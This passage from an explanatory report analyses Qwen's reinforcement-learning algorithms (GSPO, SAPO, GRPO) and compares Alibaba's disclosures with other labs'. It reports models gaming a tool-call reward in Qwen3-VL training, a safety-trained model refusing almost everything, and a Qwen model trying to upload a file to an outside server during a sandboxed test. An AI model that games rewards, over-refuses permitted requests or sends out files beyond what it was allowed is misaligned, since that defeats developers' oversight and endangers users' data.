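Clipping limits this noise in only one direction. It stops a token's probability from rising further in good responses and from falling further in bad ones, but a token in a bad response whose probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.2 still gets a weight of 20.

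Zheng and colleagues call GRPO's objective "ill-posed". They argue that training should apply importance ratios to whole responses rather than individual tokens, because the reward is for the whole response. This argument is not conclusive. A token's ratio is noisy because it is based on one sample, but each update averages over a great many tokens, so much of the noise may cancel out. A whole response's ratio is also based on one sample, from a vast number of possible responses. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether token ratios do real harm.

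### One ratio for each response

GSPO maximizes

$$\mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{GSPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(s_i\hat{A}_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(s_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big)\right]$$

where $G$ is the number of responses to a prompt, $\hat{A}_i$ is the advantage of response $y_i$, and $s_i$ is a single importance ratio for the whole response:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\log\rho_{i,t}\right)$$

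Here $|y_i|$ is the response's length in tokens and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the ratio that GRPO would use for token $t$. The formula divides the new probability of the response by the old one and takes the $|y_i|$-th root, which gives the geometric mean of the token ratios.

The difference from GRPO is clearest in the gradients, which give the direction of each update. Leaving out clipping, one response contributes

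$$\text{GRPO:}\quad \hat{A}_i\,\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \rho_{i,t}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})$$

$$\text{GSPO:}\quad \hat{A}_i\,s_i\,\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})$$

GRPO gives each token its own weight, while GSPO gives all tokens in a response the same one.

The team's experiment used an upper limit of 1.0004 on $s$. Suppose a response of 1,000 tokens has a positive advantage. If its total log-probability has risen by 0.35, then $s$ = exp(0.35/1000) = 1.00035 and GSPO still uses the response in the update. If it has risen by 0.5, $s$ is 1.0005 and GSPO leaves the whole response out. Training therefore stops reinforcing this response once it has become about 1.5 times as likely.

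A single token can move $s$ much further than that. If one token's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.1, its log-probability falls by 1.61, and $s$ falls by about 0.0016 even if no other token changes. This would take $s$ well below the lower limit of 0.9997. If the response had a negative advantage, GSPO would then discard all 1,000 tokens, where GRPO would discard only one. Keeping $s$ stable therefore depends on the rises and falls in token log-probabilities largely cancelling out across the response.

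The length-adjusted ratio is also not the correct importance-sampling weight. A response whose log-probability has risen by 0.35 is exp(0.35) = 1.42 times as likely as before, so it should be weighted by that amount, but GSPO gives it a weight of 1.00035. Zheng and colleagues adjust for length because a few tokens could otherwise change the ratio dramatically, and responses of different lengths would need different limits. With this adjustment, though, $s$ hardly reweights anything and mainly determines which responses are left out.

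The team also describes GSPO-token, a variant for cases such as multi-turn conversations, where a developer may want to reward some parts of a response more than others. It keeps the value of $s$ and the clipping rule but allows a separate advantage for each token. If all the advantages in a response are equal, GSPO-token is mathematically the same as GSPO.

### Mixture-of-experts models and Routing Replay

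Token ratios are especially unstable in MoE models, where an update can change which experts process a token. Zheng and colleagues found that in the 48-layer Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, about 10% of the experts activated for the same response differed after each update. The two probabilities in a token's ratio then come from partly different networks, so the ratio can change sharply even if the update was small.

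The team's earlier remedy was Routing Replay, which recorded which experts the older model had used for each token and made the current model use the same ones when computing the ratios. GRPO did not converge properly on the MoE model without it. But Routing Replay requires extra memory and communication between processors, and it can limit the model's capacity by making it reuse the older model's choice of experts.

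Zheng and colleagues say GSPO removes the need for Routing Replay. They reason that an MoE model remains a competent language model when its routing changes, so the probability of a whole response stays fairly steady while the probabilities of single tokens jump. This again assumes that the changes in token probabilities largely cancel out.

Developers generate responses with one program and train with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities, so teams often recompute the old probabilities in the training program. The Qwen team thinks GSPO might make this step unnecessary, because small errors matter less in an average over a whole response, but reports no experiment on this.

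### The team's experiment

Zheng and colleagues compared GSPO with GRPO on a model fine-tuned from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, splitting each batch into four mini-batches. For GSPO, they set the clipping limits 0.0003 below and 0.0004 above 1. For GRPO, they carefully tuned the limits to 0.2 below and 0.27 above 1, and added Routing Replay. They tracked the training reward and performance on three benchmarks: AIME'24, LiveCodeBench and CodeForces, which rates performance in programming contests. GSPO trained stably throughout and performed better than GRPO with the same computing time and number of queries.

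GSPO learned more than GRPO even though it clipped a fraction of tokens about two orders of magnitude larger. The team sees this as further evidence that GRPO's token-level signal is noisy. Part of the gap in clipping arises because GSPO discards every token in a response at once. Another possible explanation for the result is that GSPO works well because it discards so many outdated responses.

The published evidence for GSPO's advantage is a set of training curves from one main model, with no repeated runs. The team also reports using GSPO to train "the latest Qwen3 models", but does not name those models or compare versions trained with and without GSPO.

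### Tests by other researchers

Several outside tests support the claim that GSPO is more stable than GRPO without Routing Replay. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts*, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with both. GSPO raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 74.2 to 76.4, while GRPO collapsed early in training and lowered it to 71.5. *ARLArena* (2026) identifies sequence-level clipping as a key factor in stabilizing agents that act over many turns.

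It is less clear that GSPO makes Routing Replay unnecessary. *PR²* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on four sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Updates per batch | GRPO | GRPO with Routing Replay | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.7 | 37.6 | 35.8 |
| 4 | 30.6 | 33.2 | 36.5 |
| 8 | 30.3 | 33.7 | 33.2 |

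GSPO beat plain GRPO in all three settings, but it beat GRPO with Routing Replay only at four updates per batch, the number the Qwen team used in its own experiment. Dong and colleagues also tested their own method, which predicts how the routing will change and replays the predicted experts. Their method scored between 41.9 and 46.8, so replay seems to have benefits that GSPO alone does not provide.

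The reason for GSPO's stability is also in dispute. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at Alibaba, suspected in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* that the stability comes from clipping rather than from the importance weights. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with a close equivalent of GSPO, and again with $s$ removed as a weight but still used to decide what to clip. The two learning curves mostly overlapped. They call this result preliminary, but it is to be expected, because their clipping limits were 0.0006 and 0.0008, and weights that close to 1 can hardly affect training.

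Yao and colleagues also trained a small dense model on grade-school mathematics using a version of GRPO without the token weights. Performance was nearly identical with and without the weights, but training collapsed when they also removed clipping. If the weights had been adding harmful noise, removing them should have helped. The weights may still add such noise in large MoE models, where token ratios vary more.

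Other algorithms work well without clipping whole responses. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GMPO matched GSPO's average score of 76.4. Like GSPO, GMPO takes a geometric mean of the token ratios, but it clips each ratio separately. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compares three methods on a dense model with 8 billion parameters. GSPO clearly beat DAPO, a variant of GRPO, but CISPO, which caps each token's ratio without discarding the token, was slightly better than GSPO later in training. Token ratios can therefore work well, at least in a dense model, if the algorithm handles extreme values differently from GRPO.

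*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (Min, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection, that GSPO gives every token in a response the same weight even though a few tokens may decide whether a solution is right. This is true, but GRPO is not much better. It also gives every token the same advantage, and its token ratios measure how far probabilities have moved, not which steps were responsible for the result. In the paper's tests, GSPO and GRPO scored within about a point of each other on average. A mixture of token and sequence ratios beat GSPO by 4.3 points on the 30-billion-parameter model, so token ratios may still be useful.

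### The Qwen team revises its view

In November 2025, the team proposed another replacement in *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). They point out that a few tokens with large changes can make GSPO discard a response in which most tokens have barely changed. Their measurements suggest that this could happen often. The variance of the tokens' log-ratios within a response was usually below 0.02. If the tokens in a 10,000-token response changed independently with a variance of 0.02, $s$ would typically move by about 0.0014, which is several times GSPO's clipping limits.

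Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization (SAPO) returns to token ratios and replaces the hard limit with a gradual one. It multiplies each token's contribution to the gradient by

$$\mathrm{sech}^2\!\left(\frac{\tau\,(\rho_{i,t}-1)}{2}\right)$$

which is 1 when the token's probability has not changed and shrinks smoothly as the ratio moves away from 1. The constant $\tau$ sets how fast it shrinks. With $\tau$ = 1, a token that has risen from 0.1 to 0.5 keeps about 7% of its contribution, and the other tokens are unaffected. In a 1,000-token response with a positive advantage, the same rise could make GSPO discard everything. SAPO uses a slightly larger $\tau$ for negative advantages, because making one token less likely raises the probability of many others, most of them irrelevant.

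Gao and colleagues tested SAPO on another model fine-tuned from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, using the GSPO paper's settings and four mini-batches. This time, GSPO and GRPO with Routing Replay both collapsed early, while SAPO trained for longer and reached higher scores. This result is strong evidence against the July claim that GSPO had fundamentally solved the instability of MoE training, because it comes from the same team and nearly the same setup. The team used SAPO to train the Qwen3-VL models, but acknowledges that all the methods, including SAPO, may eventually become unstable.

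In December, the team also revised the theory. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, defended the use of token-level objectives for whole-response rewards. Chujie Zheng is the first author of both this paper and the one that introduced GSPO. The new argument starts from the proper importance weight for a whole response, which is the product of its token ratios. If each ratio is $1+\delta_t$ and every $\delta_t$ is small, then

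$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)} = \prod_t(1+\delta_t) \approx 1+\sum_t\delta_t$$

because products such as $\delta_1\delta_2$ are small enough to ignore. The gradient of this sum leads to the token-level objective, which is therefore a first-order approximation of the whole-response objective. For the earlier response with a log-probability gain of 0.35, spread evenly over its tokens, the approximation gives 1.35 and the exact value is 1.42. For a gain of 2, it gives about 3, while the exact value is 7.4. Token-level training is thus sound as long as the current model stays close to the one that wrote the responses.

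The team tested this on a model fine-tuned from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, with 4,096 mathematics problems and 1,024 responses per update. Its experiments took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours in total. With one update per batch, a simple token-level method was the most stable and scored best. Dividing by response length kept training stable but lowered the scores. Training soon collapsed if the team did not correct for differences between the program that generated responses and the one that trained the model. Routing Replay did not help in this setting.

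With more updates per batch, training collapsed early unless it used both clipping and Routing Replay. For two updates, it worked best to replay the experts that the training program had selected for the older model. For four or eight, it was better to replay those that the generating program had used. The team acknowledges that Routing Replay biases the objective because it trains the model with experts that it might not choose by itself.

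These findings contradict much of the July paper's reasoning. A token-level objective is not inherently ill-posed, and the main dangers are outdated responses and numerical mismatch. Routing Replay also looks more useful than it did in July, when the team presented it as a workaround that GSPO had made unnecessary.

But the December experiments did not include GSPO. The team left clipping whole responses to future work because clipping tokens "has worked decently". The results do not show that GSPO needs Routing Replay or that it performs worse than the new method. They do give reason to doubt GSPO's length adjustment, because its gradient also divides by response length, although the team tested this division only in a token-level objective. The failure without a correction for numerical differences is also a reason to test GSPO's supposed tolerance of them before relying on it.

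### The reward comes from outside

GSPO optimizes whatever reward a developer gives it and does not itself define good behavior. The reward enters the formula only as one number per response, whether it comes from a verifier, a reward model or a safety classifier.

In the Qwen3Guard experiment, the model trained with GSPO refused almost everything under the safety-only reward and seldom refused under the hybrid reward. More stable training lets developers optimize a reward for longer, which also gives the model more time to learn to exploit any flaws in that reward.

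## What Qwen discloses compared with other laboratories

An outsider cannot tell from GSPO's formula what behavior Alibaba rewarded in a particular model. That depends on the training data, rewards and safety tests, which Alibaba has disclosed to varying degrees since Qwen3. The Qwen team has described vision and speech models in long technical reports, but the public accounts of its 2026 flagships contain much less about post-training.

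### Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5-Omni

In November 2025, the team published a detailed account of how it trained Qwen3-VL, a family of models for text, images and video. SFT used about 1.2 million examples, a third of them text only. The model went through the data once with sequences of up to about 32,000 tokens and once with up to about 256,000, which is long enough for a textbook or a two-hour video.

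An older vision model removed queries whose answers were hard to verify. The team then used fixed rules to discard repetitive, incomplete or off-topic responses, along with anything that could lead to harmful content. Reward models scored the remaining responses for correctness, completeness, clarity and helpfulness. The team did not define harmful content or say how many examples it removed for this reason.

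For reinforcement learning on reasoning, the team collected about 30,000 problems whose answers a rule or program could check. For problems with images, an early version of the largest model made 16 attempts at each, and the team dropped those it never solved. Before training each model, the team also dropped problems that the model already solved more than 90% of the time. The team did not give the batch size, the number of training steps or the value of SAPO's constant $\tau$ in its account of this stage.

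The account is unusually frank about reward hacking. The team trained some of the models to answer questions about images by calling tools over several turns. It rewarded correct final answers and sound interpretation of the tools' output, using other Qwen models as judges. In early experiments, the models tended to make only one tool call, whatever the task, because that was enough to earn both rewards. The team then added a third reward, which compared the number of calls with a target that Qwen2.5-VL-72B had estimated from the task's difficulty. This discourages the shortcut, but a model could presumably still reach the target by making pointless calls.

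The team used general reinforcement learning to reward following instructions and matching human preferences for helpfulness, factual accuracy and style. It also used this stage to reduce faults such as mixed languages and endless repetition. These faults are too rare in ordinary training for penalties to have much effect, so the team collected prompts known to provoke them. In its evaluation, the team listed three benchmarks under "Alignment and Subjective Tasks". They test conversation over several turns, false statements about images and complex instructions, but not whether the model gives harmful responses.

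The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), from April, covers a model that also takes sound as input and can answer in speech. One part, the Thinker, writes the text, and another, the Talker, speaks it. The Thinker's post-training had three stages:

- **Specialist distillation.** The team trained separate teachers for areas such as coding, vision and audio, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning. The teachers then generated data for training a single model.
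- **On-policy distillation.** The model gave worse answers to spoken questions than to written ones. The team had it answer the written version of a question and then trained it to give the same answer to the spoken version.
- **Interaction-aligned reinforcement learning.** The team rewarded the model for keeping to one language, maintaining a consistent persona and continuing to follow instructions in long conversations.

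The second stage differs from the method of the same name in Qwen3, where the student wrote a response and a teacher supplied probabilities for each token. The report has no formula, but the simplest loss that fits its description is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x_{\text{text}})}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x_{\text{audio}})\big]$$

where $x_{\text{text}}$ and $x_{\text{audio}}$ are the written and spoken versions of a question. This is close to ordinary SFT on the model's own best answers. It gives the model no practice at recovering from the mistakes it makes when it listens, which was the main attraction of the Qwen3 method.

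The team trained the Talker with DPO on preference pairs from human annotators, then with GSPO using rule-based rewards. It does not explain why it chose GSPO five months after proposing SAPO as a replacement.

The report breaks down about 4 trillion tokens of pretraining data by type, but it gives no data amounts for any of the Thinker's three stages. It also doesn't name the Thinker's reinforcement learning algorithm or explain how the team computed its rewards. Its account of post-training doesn't mention safety training.

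The test scores let readers check whether the team met one of its aims, adding speech without weakening other abilities. On 14 text benchmarks, the larger Omni model scored lower than the comparable Qwen3.5 model on 12, mostly by less than 3 points. It tied on IFEval and gained 1.5 points on IFBench, another test of instruction following. The team believes the second and third stages helped here, but the gain is small, and comparing two finished models cannot show which stage produced it.

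### The 2026 flagships

Alibaba calls its largest models Max. It described its reinforcement learning approach for Qwen3.7-Max only in outline, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The approach separates the task from two other components that developers usually tie to it when training agents. The article lists the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

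More is known about Qwen3.8-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters that Alibaba (2026) announced on August 3. A second DeepLearning.AI article, *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, describes a single reward system that graded every output. The system ran code, judged text and rendered images against rubrics (lists of scoring criteria), and used AI agents to inspect results. To stabilize training, the team also kept the mix of tasks, difficulty levels and harnesses (the software through which a model uses tools) consistent across batches. The reward system extends Qwen3's combination of rules and model judges to longer, more practical work. But the criteria in the rubrics determine what the model learns to do, and knowing the type of grader tells readers little about those criteria.

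Qwen3.8-Max was the first Max model with downloadable weights. The downloadable version handles only text and lacks the full 1-million-token context window, so outsiders can examine only part of the product Alibaba sells.

With Qwen4-Max, launched on November 16, Alibaba returned to closed weights. The most detailed account of the launch post is Park (2026), *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, on a Korean forum for PyTorch users. The model again has a backbone of 2.4 trillion parameters but uses 71 billion per token, down from 95 billion. Another 328 billion parameters store representations of short token sequences, which the model can look up with little computation.

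Alibaba explained three changes to the architecture without giving detailed formulas. It also published a pretraining loss curve, but the horizontal axis shows the percentage of training completed, so readers cannot tell how many tokens the model was trained on. The company was more candid about results, publishing scores on 16 benchmarks, including 12 on which a competitor scored higher than Qwen4-Max.

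Post-training got less attention in the coverage. Deutscher (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations*, explains the architecture and the token savings but does not mention fine-tuning data, rewards or a reinforcement learning algorithm. Architecture is easier to present as an advance, and describing it probably reveals less about how the company shapes its product.

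### Safety training for Qwen4-Max

Alibaba made safety part of the Qwen4-Max launch. According to Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, the company removed training data meant to improve cyberattack skills and kept data for defensive work, such as finding and fixing software flaws. It also added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *Alibaba presenta Qwen4-Max, un modelo de IA que prioriza la ciberdefensa* (2026), a story from the news agency EFE published by ABC Color, also reports that the company removed data.

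Removing training data is meant to stop a model from acquiring a skill. Safety training usually leaves the knowledge in place and teaches the model not to share it, so a successful jailbreak can still bring it out.

Removing dangerous training data works best when it is easy to separate from useful data. In cybersecurity the two overlap because attackers and defenders both have to find flaws, so a set of vulnerable programs with their repairs can teach both attack and defense. The effect of the removal on Qwen4-Max therefore depends on what Alibaba classified as dangerous.

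Alibaba's claims, as Stan reports them, include no test results and don't specify how the company identified the attack data, how much it removed, or whether it removed the data from pretraining, post-training or both. They also don't specify the amount or method of the added safety training, which could have been SFT, reinforcement learning with a classifier such as Qwen3Guard, or something else.

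To judge the data removal, outsiders would need scores on both attack and defense tasks, ideally for models trained with and without the removed data. To judge the safety training, they would need refusal rates on both dangerous requests and harmless questions about chemistry and biology, since the Qwen3Guard experiment showed that a safety score alone is not enough.

Closed weights offer some protection, because Alibaba can block abusive users of its service and nobody outside can retrain the model to undo its safety training. The smaller Qwen4 models that Alibaba plans to release openly will not have this protection. Park reports that they will use the same generation of training techniques as the flagship, but it is unclear whether that includes the removal of attack data. If it does, the removal will matter more for those models than for Qwen4-Max, because retraining can strip out refusals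 more easily than it can supply a missing skill.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton have tried to measure how open developers are. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), published by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each item a company discloses adequately. The researchers asked the companies to submit reports about themselves. Six did not, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Anthropic, so the researchers gathered the information for them. They also used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed.

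Alibaba scored 26 in the December 2025 edition, below DeepSeek at 32 and the mean of 41. IBM scored highest, at 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14. OpenAI lost 14 points compared with 2024 and Meta lost 29, although the researchers had made several indicators stricter. Among the six companies scored in every edition since 2023, Anthropic now ranks second, while OpenAI and Meta have fallen from the top two places to the bottom two.

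In every area the Index covers, companies that release their weights scored better on the whole than those that do not. However, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which all release weights, were in the bottom half.

Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* awards Alibaba 6 points for Qwen3 on the first 34 indicators, which cover data, computing resources and development. Alibaba earned these points by disclosing the sources and purposes of synthetic data, the size of the training data, the provider of computing power, the stages of training and the objective of each stage. It got no point for training code because it released none.

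Alibaba also received no points for human annotation. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* mentions annotators who assessed solutions, but the researchers could not tell whether this was the only human labeling, who employed the annotators or what instructions they had. Those instructions matter for alignment because labelers' judgments shape the reward model. The researchers also found that the privacy policy of Alibaba's chatbot, Qwen Chat, allows Alibaba to use "de-identified user content" to improve its models. Alibaba does not specify which of its other products supply training data.

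The Index is a poor guide to how much detail a laboratory discloses. Alibaba earned the point for training stages because the researchers counted three stages of pretraining and two of post-training, but the flagships went through four stages of post-training. The researchers seem to have counted the two goals that introduce the pipeline. This did not change the score, because the indicator is worth one point either way. Their sample answer for the objectives indicator gives about one sentence to each stage, so a laboratory that writes five sentences can earn the same two points as one that explains its methods over many pages.

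The total also gives disclosure of water use, carbon emissions or an organization chart as much weight as disclosure of how a model was trained. Alibaba's score of 26 is good evidence that it leaves out a great deal, but it does not show that Alibaba says less about post-training than a company with a higher score. The December 2025 edition also predates the 2026 flagship models.

### Algorithms, data, rewards, values and tests

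Qwen discloses the most about its algorithms. The GSPO and SAPO papers include formulas, clipping limits and failed runs, which gave other researchers enough detail to test the team's claims and dispute some of them. DeepSeek gave similar detail when it published GRPO. OpenAI introduced PPO in 2017, and Anthropic published its constitutional training method in 2022, but neither company gives a comparable technical account of how it trains its current models. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) discloses more than any of these companies. When it released Olmo 3 in November 2025, it published the training code as well as the weights and a full report.

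Ai2 also released Olmo 3's training data, including the SFT examples, preference pairs and reinforcement learning problems. Outsiders can therefore search for the examples behind a particular behavior, or change the data and train again. Qwen's reports at best describe the data and give the number of examples, and DeepSeek's are similar. The system cards that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with their models usually describe training data only by broad category.

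The Qwen reports explain which tasks use rule-based rewards and which use a model as judge, and often name the judge. The Qwen3Guard report gives an exact reward formula, though for a separate 4-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 is about as specific, describing rule-based rewards for correct answers and proper format. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that they use written principles in training, but outsiders do not know the rewards used to train their current models.

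Anthropic and OpenAI disclose more than Qwen about how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are long public documents that describe this behavior and explain what should take priority in a conflict. The Model Spec, for example, places OpenAI's own rules above the instructions of developers who build on its models, and developers' instructions above those of users. The Qwen reports contain nothing comparable. They give six criteria for the people and models that labeled Qwen2.5's responses, list harm categories for Qwen3Guard, and mention principles for Qwen2 without listing them. Readers can't work out from these what a Qwen model should do when a developer's instructions harm the user, or when a request is legal but risky.

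The gap is just as wide for safety tests. OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards report how often a model gives harmful responses, how well it resists jailbreaks, and how much it could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The Qwen2 report compared harmful responses in four categories, and the Qwen2.5 report omitted even this comparison. Companies choose and run most of the tests in their own system cards, so the cards are not neutral evidence either, but they do commit the company to specific results that others can challenge.

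An engineer who wants to reproduce a training method will learn far more from Qwen than from Anthropic or OpenAI. Most of the outside tests of GSPO were possible only because Alibaba had released the weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Anthropic and OpenAI disclose more about what they are aiming for and how dangerous they believe their models to be.

Open weights only partly substitute for stated safety aims. Stan reports that in October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere said the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test. Anyone with the weights can run a similar test, but without a public standard for how Qwen agents should treat users' files, it is hard to tell whether Alibaba's safety training failed to prevent such behavior or never covered it.
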